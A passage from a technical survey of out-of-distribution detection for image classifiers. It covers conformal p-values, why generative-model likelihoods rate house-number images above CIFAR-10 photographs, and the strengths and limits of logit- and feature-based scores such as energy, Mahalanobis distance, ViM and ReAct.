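p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with s(Xᵢ) ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1),

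where n is the number of calibration examples and a low score s means that an input looks unfamiliar. If x comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the probability that p(x) is at or below a level t is at most t. Flagging inputs with p(x) ≤ 0.05 therefore causes false alarms on at most 5% of ID inputs, on average.

The guarantee requires only that the new input and the calibration examples are *exchangeable*, meaning every order of them is equally likely. With 999 calibration examples, a new ID input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50. If eleven calibration examples score no higher than the new input, its p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012, and the detector flags it.

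We can use the twenty animals from the first section's invented example for calibration, with the largest softmax probability as the score. No animal scores as low as the aeroplane at 0.52, so its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the detector flags it at the 5% level. The aeroplane at 0.58 scores higher than one animal, so its p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, and the detector accepts it. The other three aeroplanes have even higher p-values, so the detector catches one of the five. The guarantee on false alarms still holds.

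The guarantee does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. A random score would have the same false-alarm guarantee and catch about 5% of aeroplanes. In the bell-curve example, a conformal test that flags high values would catch about 64% of OOD inputs with mean 2 but almost none of those with mean −2. The share it catches depends on how well the score separates the two distributions, and the calibration examples contain no information about that.

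The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a designer usually has only one. With 99 calibration examples, the true false-alarm rate would be between about 2% and 10% for 95% of calibration sets. With 999 examples, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that remain valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. In their experiments, the stricter p-values sometimes caught fewer outliers.

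When OOD inputs are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. If one input in a thousand is OOD, 10,000 inputs include about 10 OOD ones. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag about 500 ID inputs, so at most about 2% of its flags would be correct. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, can limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. Other standard methods can fail because all the p-values depend on the same calibration examples. For example, Fisher's test combines p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. It should raise a false alarm on 5% of clean batches, but it does so on 20.5% when the batches are three times as large as the calibration set.

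### Which assumptions real data meet

Exchangeability is the easiest of these assumptions to satisfy. It approximately holds if a company sets aside a random sample of recent inputs for calibration and the next inputs come from the same source. It fails after a covariate shift. For example, a new camera may lower the scores of ordinary cats and dogs, and the detector may then reject far more than 5% of them. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values to guide the design of new samples, cites extensions to covariate shift that weight the calibration examples, which requires some knowledge of how the inputs have changed.

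Images also have bounded size, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The other geometric assumptions are less likely to hold. Convexity is implausible for photographs, since the average of two cat pictures is a double exposure, not a picture of a cat. Smoothness is more plausible for a few physical measurements than for raw images. If images lie on a thin surface within the space of all pixel values, as researchers often suppose, their distribution has no density in that space.

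Disjoint supports are plausible for photographs of aeroplanes and cats, but much less so for near-OOD inputs, where a blurred picture could belong to either distribution. A minimum gap is a stronger assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri consider it reasonable when the two kinds of data differ in content or style, or when a well-trained network separates them in its features. But their learner must be given the size of the gap in advance, and nobody can measure it from ID data alone. A gap between images also does not ensure a gap between features because, as Li and colleagues point out, a network may never have learned what distinguishes the OOD inputs.

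Fang and colleagues defend assuming finitely many ID distributions by arguing that researchers have only finitely many datasets. This is a weak defence, because having a few datasets does not mean that a new hospital's patients will follow one of a few known distributions.

Recent theorems still rely on assumptions about the OOD source. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, study detectors that score an image by how well it matches text descriptions of the known classes. They assume that a model learns a series of environments and that the OOD images for one environment come from the others. Their theorems guarantee a minimum AUROC if ID images match the descriptions much better on average than OOD images do. If the averages are close, the guarantees do not rule out a detector that accepts nearly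 as many OOD images as ID ones. Calculating the difference between the averages requires images from the OOD environments, which are available in their setting but not when the OOD source is new.

Detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, even though no one has shown that the data meet any of these conditions exactly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the benchmark data may have helpful properties, and that requiring a guarantee for every domain in a collection is too demanding. Their theorems cover the worst domain an adversary could choose, but the OOD inputs in a benchmark, and most of those in ordinary use, are not chosen to defeat the detector. A theory of average cases might therefore be more encouraging, but it would have to assume which OOD sources are common.

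## Experiments on models that estimate the density of inputs

The most direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to estimate how common such inputs were in training. A designer fits a *generative model* to the training inputs, without using their labels, and computes the density, or *likelihood*, that the model assigns to each new input. The detector flags inputs with low likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed the idea in 1994 as a safeguard for neural networks. By 2018, generative models could produce convincing images, which made the method look promising for photographs.

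### How generative models produce a likelihood

A *normalizing flow* is an invertible function that turns an image x into a list z with the same number of values. Training adjusts the function so that z resembles a sample from a simple distribution, the *prior*, which is usually a standard normal distribution. The log-likelihood of an image is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|.

The first term is the log density of z under the prior. The second, the volume term, accounts for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x.

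An *autoregressive* model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it in a fixed order. The likelihood of the whole image is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the actual pixel values. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) generates each image from a random code. Computing an image's exact likelihood would require averaging over every possible code, so researchers compute a lower bound or an estimate. Diffusion models also have a likelihood, because their step-by-step removal of noise can be rewritten as a flow.

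### House numbers that score higher than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits. They reported results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

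| Glow trained on | Its training images | Test images from the same collection | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The house numbers had systematically higher likelihoods than the training photographs.

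In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 6.3% for a flow on the same pair, far below the 50% of random scoring. Reversing the score would raise this to 93.7%, but it would lower the AUROC from 98.7% to 1.3% for a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure in other pairs of datasets. Glow trained on CelebA's celebrity photographs assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, and Glow trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and a VAE had the same problem on both pairs in the table. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training earlier would not have helped either, because the gap was present throughout.

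Models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high density to images of house numbers but do not generate such images. Any explanation has to account for both facts.

### The typical set

In many dimensions, a distribution can have its highest density in a region where samples almost never fall. Take a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values. At distance r from the origin, its log density is

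log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log(2π) − r²/2,

which is highest at the origin. But, as in the earlier example with 100 dimensions, a sample's distance from the origin is close to the square root of the number of dimensions, here about 55. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58.

The log density at the origin is about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample, a factor of about 10^667. Samples still rarely fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072-dimensional space divides its volume by 2^3,072, or about 10^925, which far outweighs the higher density.

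The *typical set* consists of the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average over the distribution. In this example it is a thin shell with a radius of about 55. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that images of house numbers, like the origin, have too high a density to be typical. They proposed a test that can flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. It measures the difference between a batch's average negative log-likelihood and the training average, and flags the batch if this difference is larger than those for 99% of batches resampled from held-out familiar images.

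For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. PixelCNN trained on clothing assigned nearly the same range of likelihoods to NotMNIST, a collection of printed letters, as it did to clothing. The test flagged about 1% of the NotMNIST batches, because a test that uses only the likelihood can't separate two collections whose likelihoods match.

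Testing inputs in batches also makes OOD detection easier than it usually is. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that a deployed system seldom receives batches in which every input is ID or every input is OOD.

Whether an input is *typical* also depends on what we measure. Li and colleagues compare two properties of samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution, their distance from the origin and the average of their coordinates. The origin is atypical by distance but typical by average, since the average of a sample's coordinates is close to zero. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is typical by distance, since it lies 55 from the origin like an ordinary sample. It is atypical by average, since nearly all samples average within about 0.05 of zero. Using the log density settles which property to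 measure, but density itself depends on how we describe the input.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a more general version of the typical-set test worked well in the settings where likelihood had failed, and concludes that those failures alone do not prove the models are badly calibrated. Typicality explains how an image can have a high density and still never appear among the samples, but not why the model assigns such high densities to images of house numbers.

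### Simple images and the choice of prior

One reason is that house numbers have less contrast. Suppose a model is a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and an unfamiliar source has the same mean but half the standard deviation. The average log density of the source's inputs is higher than that of the training inputs by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats in total. The source lies inside the training distribution, like the narrow bell curve in the first section.

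In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. They approximated the log-likelihood with a quadratic and assumed that the two collections of images have the same mean, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The approximation predicts a higher average likelihood for the collection with the lower variance. The variances of SVHN's three colour channels, summed over the image, were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

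As predicted, moving every pixel value towards middle grey raised the likelihood of both collections, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

The same derivation suggests that replacing the normal distribution with another standard prior would not help. The sign of the difference stays the same for a Laplace or logistic prior, and for any other prior whose log density curves downwards everywhere. This is a mathematical argument about constant-volume flows, not an experiment, and it does not cover priors with several separate peaks. In the ordinary Glow model, the prior's term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, but the volume term outweighed this difference.

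Contrast is only one aspect of simplicity. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Serrà and colleagues found that flows assign higher likelihoods to simpler collections of images and proposed correcting the likelihood with a measure of each image's complexity.

### Local pixel statistics

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside flows for the cause. These flows consist of *coupling layers*, each of which leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to transform the rest:

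y = (x_change + t) × exp(s),

where a neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged values. The volume term is the sum of the scales, so training rewards large ones. But a large scale also makes y large, which lowers its density under the prior, unless t almost cancels x_change. The likelihood is therefore high when the network can predict the changed pixels from the unchanged ones.

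In a common design, the two sets of pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so each pixel to be predicted has neighbours among the network's inputs. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in nearly every image, so a flow trained only on clothing could accurately predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits. Large patches of one colour, common in images of house numbers, are especially easy to predict.

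Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to prevent this shortcut. They made each layer predict one half of the image from the other, but the first layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. A third design forced that information through three layers before a layer could use it. With this design, the flow trained on clothing assigned a higher average likelihood to clothing than to digits.

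Adding a bottleneck of 10 or 50 values to the networks inside the coupling layers also worked for clothing images, and it did not lower their likelihood. However, a flow trained on CelebA still assigned slightly higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces.

These experiments are better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and likelihood, because they changed the suspected cause and the ranking changed with it. However, they apply directly only to flows with coupling layers, and PixelCNN and VAEs, which have no coupling layers, also fail. The flows had enough capacity to separate the two collections. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one collection and lower that of the other, it separated them.

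Likelihood detected out-of-distribution inputs much better when the models were trained on features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to 1,792 features from a classifier trained on ImageNet. The AUROC was close to 100% for flows trained on CelebA or SVHN features, and 73% for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features and tested against SVHN. Some of the improvement came from the classifier, which had learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs.

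On tables of measurements, flows also assigned higher likelihoods to the familiar data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the failure as rare for such data, so the results for images should not count against density estimation for all kinds of data.

### Misestimation and low intrinsic dimension

Maximum-likelihood training scores a model only on its density at the training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with bounded density, there is another model with the same density at every training image and arbitrarily high density at any finite set of other images. The second model moves probability from places between the training images into tiny regions around those other images. Both models have the same training score, so we can't use it to choose the better detector.

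Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the failure to errors of this kind. If CIFAR-10's distribution gives almost no probability to house numbers, a high likelihood for them is an estimation error. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) makes a similar argument with a one-dimensional example. Suppose half the training values lie close to −1 and half close to 1, and we fit a single bell curve. The best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation about 1, so its density is highest at 0, where there are no data.

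Kamkari and colleagues use *local intrinsic dimension* to explain how such an error can be large in density but tiny in probability. Local intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while staying in the region where the model concentrates its probability. Simple images, such as digits, have fewer such directions than pictures of clothing.

Their example is a three-dimensional model with two clusters. The familiar cluster is shaped like a pancake, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The unfamiliar cluster is shaped like a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. If the needle has a small share δ of the total probability, the ratio of the density at its centre to the density at the pancake's centre is about

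δσ / ε.

With σ = 1, δ = 10^−6 and ε = 10^−7, the ratio is 10. Only one in a million of the model's samples would come from the needle, yet the density at the needle's centre would be ten times as high.

Kamkari and colleagues used this explanation to build a detector that flags an image if either its likelihood or its estimated intrinsic dimension falls below its respective threshold. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the independent directions in which a small change in z noticeably changes the image. Under a flow trained on images of clothing, images of digits had higher likelihoods than images of clothing but lower estimated dimensions, as the explanation predicts.

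Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause, because their flows also assigned lower likelihoods to their own generated images than to some unfamiliar ones. Generated images come from exactly the distribution whose density the model computes, so there is no error of fit for those images. But a narrow peak of density around digits is still an error in estimating the distribution of clothing images, even if the peak contains too little probability to affect the samples. The two explanations are therefore closer than the dispute suggests. Neither explains why the peaks coincide with real digits and house numbers, and Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding about local pixel patterns to explain this.

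### Repairs and where they fail

A *likelihood-ratio* detector compares two models. Ren and colleagues, whose method Kirichenko and colleagues describe, argued that an image's background dominates its likelihood. They trained a second model on distorted data to capture the background, and used the score

log p(x) − log p_background(x).

If both models predict a plain background equally well, the background's contribution cancels in the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio would be the best score if the background model matched the density of the OOD inputs, but nothing ensures that it does. The complexity correction works similarly, with an image-compression program in place of the second model. An image that compresses well needs a higher likelihood to count as familiar.

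Another score, called *reconstruction*, uses a diffusion model. The detector adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original, because the model should restore images similar to its training data more accurately. Kamkari and colleagues compared this score with the others, using the same trained flow for all the flow methods and the same diffusion model for all the diffusion methods. The table gives AUROC, and each heading names the training collection first.

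| Score | FashionMNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 7.3% | 6.3% | 39.1% | 98.7% |
| Flow: complexity correction | 93.9% | 83.5% | 47.9% | 77.1% |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 66.6% | 29.9% | 39.6% | 30.2% |
| Flow: two thresholds | 95.1% | 93.6% | 65.5% | 98.7% |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 24.0% | 6.4% | 36.0% | 99.6% |
| Diffusion: reconstruction | 97.0% | 87.6% | 63.0% | 98.4% |
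| Diffusion: likelihood ratio | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.3% | 32.6% |
| Diffusion: two thresholds | 91.2% | 94.4% | 64.8% | 99.6% |

The complexity correction and both likelihood ratios did much worse than plain likelihood in the last column. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that these methods are too closely tailored to the well-known failures, since researchers often leave easy dataset pairs out of their comparisons. A detector that works on house numbers only when the training images are more complex is of little use to someone who does not know what inputs to expect.

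Reconstruction was the strongest of the existing methods in the table, but it relied on a separately trained network to measure how similar two images are. No method in the table exceeded 66% for CelebA images given to a model trained on CIFAR-10. A normalized autoencoder, designed for detection with some loss of image quality, reached 88.7% on that pair.

The results for two thresholds somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve in practice. For each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that detected the most OOD images, and a designer cannot find that pair without examples of those images. They also had to adapt the diffusion likelihood ratio to a different kind of diffusion model, which helps explain why its results differ from those in the original paper.

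Ensembles have not reliably fixed the problem either. One ensemble method, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, lowers an input's score when several generative models assign it different likelihoods. *The Signal in the Noise* notes that training all those models takes more computation. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the good results that the method's proponents had reported.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes as a limitation that many of these repairs reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers based on the overall likelihood. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), likelihood ratios and typicality tests still perform poorly in high dimensions.

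### When a better density model detects worse

A more accurate density model can be worse at detecting OOD inputs, so inaccurate models can't be the only reason that likelihood fails. Li and colleagues tested this, starting with the previous section's bell curves, centred on 0 for ID values and on 2 for OOD values. Their model is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The accurate choice, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 85.5%. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the data very badly, but the AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best possible. The inaccurate model does better only because its error happens to suit this OOD source.

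Their second experiment used features of ImageNet photographs from a ResNet-50 classifier. They modelled each class as a bell-shaped cluster with a covariance matrix estimated from the data. The Mahalanobis distance, a common OOD score, is based on this model. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which gives every cluster the same spread in all directions. As they did so, the model's fit to the ImageNet features steadily worsened, while its detection of photographs from ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are absent from the training set, steadily improved.

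Among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, those with the worst fit were poor detectors. Detection improved with fit at first, but declined among the best-fitting flows. The two experiments show that fit to the training data does not reliably predict which density model will detect best, at least for the OOD collections tested.

Li and colleagues also tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the score. The score did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. When they added noise to the texture pictures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on the texture collection. This result undermines the main assumption behind reconstruction scores, that unfamiliar images are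 hard to restore.

An accurate density can also reflect differences that are irrelevant to the task. In another example from Li and colleagues, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall and the breeds within each are too, any one dog breed is 100 times rarer than any one cat breed. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would then rate every dog as 100 times less familiar than every cat, which doesn't help to detect aeroplanes. Li and colleagues recommend modelling a coarser description that keeps only the relevant differences, but choosing one requires some idea of what the OOD inputs will be.

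No direct reply to these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026, though some recent detectors use more information than a single likelihood. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several statistics from successive steps of a diffusion model. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric* uses the separate likelihoods at each node of a probabilistic circuit, a generative model that combines simple distributions through sums and products, but it evaluates batches rather than single inputs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests density of states estimation, among other methods, on recordings of brain activity. This method measures how common an input's value for each of several model statistics is among familiar inputs, so it can flag unusually high values as well as low ones.

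## Experiments on scores read from a trained classifier

A classifier computes features and logits for every input, so a designer can calculate an OOD score from them without fitting a separate generative model. Researchers call detectors that use such scores *post-hoc* because they are added to a network after training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) defines a post-hoc detector as one that needs no retraining and no OOD examples for calibration. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input.

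### Scores from the logits

Three common scores use only the logits f₁, …, f_K of the K classes:

maximum softmax probability = the largest of exp(fₖ) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

maximum logit = the largest of fₖ

negative energy = log [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)].

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* and showed how it relates to the other two scores. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy, and this subtraction removes the overall level of the logits.

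In the first section, logits of 4 and 1 gave a probability of 0.95 for cat, and so did logits of −6 and −9. Suppose the first pair comes from a photograph of a cat and the second from one of an aeroplane. A third photograph, of an animal that could be a cat or a dog, has logits of 4 and 4.

| Photograph | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
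| Cat | 4, 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 4.05 |
| Aeroplane | −6, −9 | 0.95 | −6 | −5.95 |
| Ambiguous animal | 4, 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 4.69 |

Softmax confidence cannot separate the cat from the aeroplane, and it ranks the ambiguous animal as the least familiar of the three. The other two scores put the aeroplane far below both animals. Energy ranks the ambiguous animal slightly above the clear cat, because higher logits for other classes raise the sum when the largest logit stays the same.

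Each score relies on an assumption about unfamiliar inputs. Softmax confidence works if unfamiliar inputs leave the network undecided between classes. The maximum logit and the energy work if such inputs produce weak evidence for every class. An aeroplane with enough cat-like features to produce logits of 10 and 1 would look familiar on all three scores.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of familiar examples. However, the training loss does not guarantee lower energy. For an example of class y, the loss is log [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)] − f_y. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the loss unchanged, since both terms rise by the same amount. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether familiar inputs end up with lower energy.

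Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax confidence on a WideResNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10. In their illustration, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images also accepted (FPR95) averaged 51.0% for softmax confidence and 33.0% for energy across six outside collections. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, so most of energy's benefit was near that threshold. On house numbers, the collection used in the illustration, energy had a slightly lower AUROC than softmax confidence, 91.0% against 91.9%.

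### Scores from the features

Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, a designer computes the mean μ_c of the features in each class c and a covariance matrix S, which describes how features vary around their class means. For an input with features z, the score is

−(z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c), for the class c that gives the highest value.

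Multiplying by S⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 5 units from the nearest class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 5²/10² = 0.25. If the 5 units are along the second feature, the squared distance is 25. The score therefore works best when unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in directions where familiar ones vary little.

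Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, point out that the method also assumes bell-shaped classes with comparable covariance, which the features of a deep network may not satisfy. Using the distance to the *k-th nearest neighbour* avoids that assumption. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the detector measures the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example:

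−‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The choice of k affects how rare inputs are scored. If the training set holds three LaPerms whose features lie apart from those of other cats, a new LaPerm will look familiar with k = 1 and unfamiliar with k = 10.

Nearest-neighbour scores also need more storage. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score needs 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, about 6 million numbers. A nearest-neighbour score that keeps the 2,048 features of all 1.28 million training images needs about 2.6 billion numbers. Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a compromise that groups the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each monitored activation in each cluster. The OOD score depends on how many of a new input's activations fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class.

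### Hybrids and activation clipping

*Virtual-logit matching* (ViM) combines logits and features. A designer first finds the main directions in which the training features vary. For each new input, the detector then takes the part of the features that lies outside those directions, the residual r, and multiplies its length by a constant α, which puts it on the same scale as the logits. The result serves as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class, and ranking inputs by the probability of that class is equivalent to using the score

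negative energy − α‖r‖.

For an input with a negative energy of 10, the extra class has a probability of about 0.2% when α‖r‖ is 4 and 88% when α‖r‖ is 12. ViM can therefore flag an input with strong logits if its features also extend in directions that are unusual for the training data.

Activation clipping, which Sun, Guo and Li introduced as ReAct in 2021, replaces each activation h entering the final layer with min(h, c). The limit c is often the 90th percentile of the training activations, and the detector usually computes the energy from the resulting logits. Suppose the cat logit is the sum of three activations. A cat with activations 2, 2 and 2 has a cat logit of 6, while an aeroplane with activations 0, 0 and 9 has a cat logit of 9. Clipping at 3 leaves the cat at 6 and lowers the aeroplane to 3. The method works when a few extreme activations cause an unfamiliar input's high logits,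 so it would not help with an aeroplane whose activations were also 2, 2 and 2.

Li and colleagues tested whether hybrid scores overcome the weaknesses of the scores they combine. They compared ViM with the sum of the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability, both put on a common scale. Both hybrids helped many models detect pictures of textures. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, neither was consistently better than the Mahalanobis score or softmax confidence alone. Combining two scores helps only when they fail on different inputs, and both will miss an image whose features match those of the training data.

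### What the features contain

A feature-based score can fail because the features do not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or because the score gives weight to the wrong features. Li and colleagues separated these causes using four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers. They took features of ImageNet photographs and of images from three outside collections (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist), then trained a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD ones. The linear classifier, which they call an oracle, learns from OOD examples that an ordinary detector would not have, so they use its performance on new images as a ceiling for feature-based scores.

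On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups. With features from ViT-G/14, a much larger vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD (100% minus its AUROC) was still over 5%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any score that uses those features.

"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear and many feature scores are not. In the earlier example with ID inputs at 0 and 2 and OOD inputs at 1, no single cut-off separates the groups, but the distance to the nearest training example does. Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible performance. The oracle's performance on last-layer features also does not limit scores that use earlier layers, which may retain information that the last layer lacks.

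Li and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant features using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to the ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

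The features contained the useful directions, but finding them required OOD examples, and the directions differed between OOD collections. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. ViM and a variant called relative Mahalanobis are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using ID data alone. On the vision transformers, they improved little on the ordinary Mahalanobis score for ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes did worse.

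A smaller experiment shows how a classifier's features can fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy on new images of those classes. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require a feature that separates cats from dogs, so the training task did not favour learning one.

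The 10-point gain from selecting directions measures the value of knowing the OOD source in advance. The theorems on learnability imply that any detector without that knowledge is at a disadvantage, whether or not it uses a classifier. The overlap between cats and dogs is a failure more specific to classifiers, because the pictures contain plenty of information to tell the two animals apart.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) uses a different set of tests and reports a similar gap between an oracle and detectors that use no OOD data. It also traces one apparent failure to an error in the benchmark, which had placed a class from the training data in the OOD set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

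The features can be even less informative outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tests post-hoc detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Distance-based scores were the strongest family, but even choosing the best one for each setting gave an average AUROC of only 55.3%. Among supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples, linear probes averaged 54.3% and small neural networks averaged 54.2%. Since the nonlinear probes did no better, the features probably contain little usable information in most of these settings. About one in six settings were exceptions, with a linear probe AUROC above 55%.

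### Doubt between classes is not unfamiliarity

Logits are a function of the last-layer features, so overlapping features make logit scores less reliable too. Li and colleagues argue that softmax confidence has a further problem, because being unsure which known class is correct is different from being unsure whether any of them is. A network can have low confidence on a familiar input that is hard to label and high confidence in a wrong label for an unfamiliar one.

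ImageNet contains many photographs of the first kind, which show objects from several classes but have only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these pictures and measured how uncertain several classifiers were about them. The average uncertainty was much higher than for other ImageNet photographs. When they used only these pictures as the ID set, logit scores separated the pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

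A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had the opposite problem with images of striped textures. It was often very confident about them, and all the logit scores tested were close to chance at detecting them. In a simpler case, a small network trained on CIFAR-10's cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, and the spread of its confidence was nearly identical to that for real trucks. The pictures were clearly dogs, so mislabelled test images do not explain the result.

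Li and colleagues then tested 14 ImageNet models against ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. Maximum logit, energy and entropy (another measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) each accepted more than 60% on average. Even with ViT-G/14, softmax confidence accepted 56.2% of ImageNet-OOD images and maximum logit accepted 44.8%.

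Random scoring would accept 95% of OOD images, so these scores contain useful information. Part of the poor result comes from ambiguous ImageNet photographs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images has to be low enough to accept most of the ambiguous ones, and it therefore also accepts many OOD images that the classifier confidently mislabels. A system that could tolerate rejecting more ID images would accept fewer OOD ones.

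*Position* (2025), a position paper and the conference version of the work, claims that supervised classifiers answer the wrong question, which is more than the experiments can establish. They show that, in common cases, a classifier's confidence does not match how familiar an input is. A confidence score can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs if confidence is usually lower on them, and how often that holds depends on the inputs a system receives.

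### The Invisible Gorilla effect

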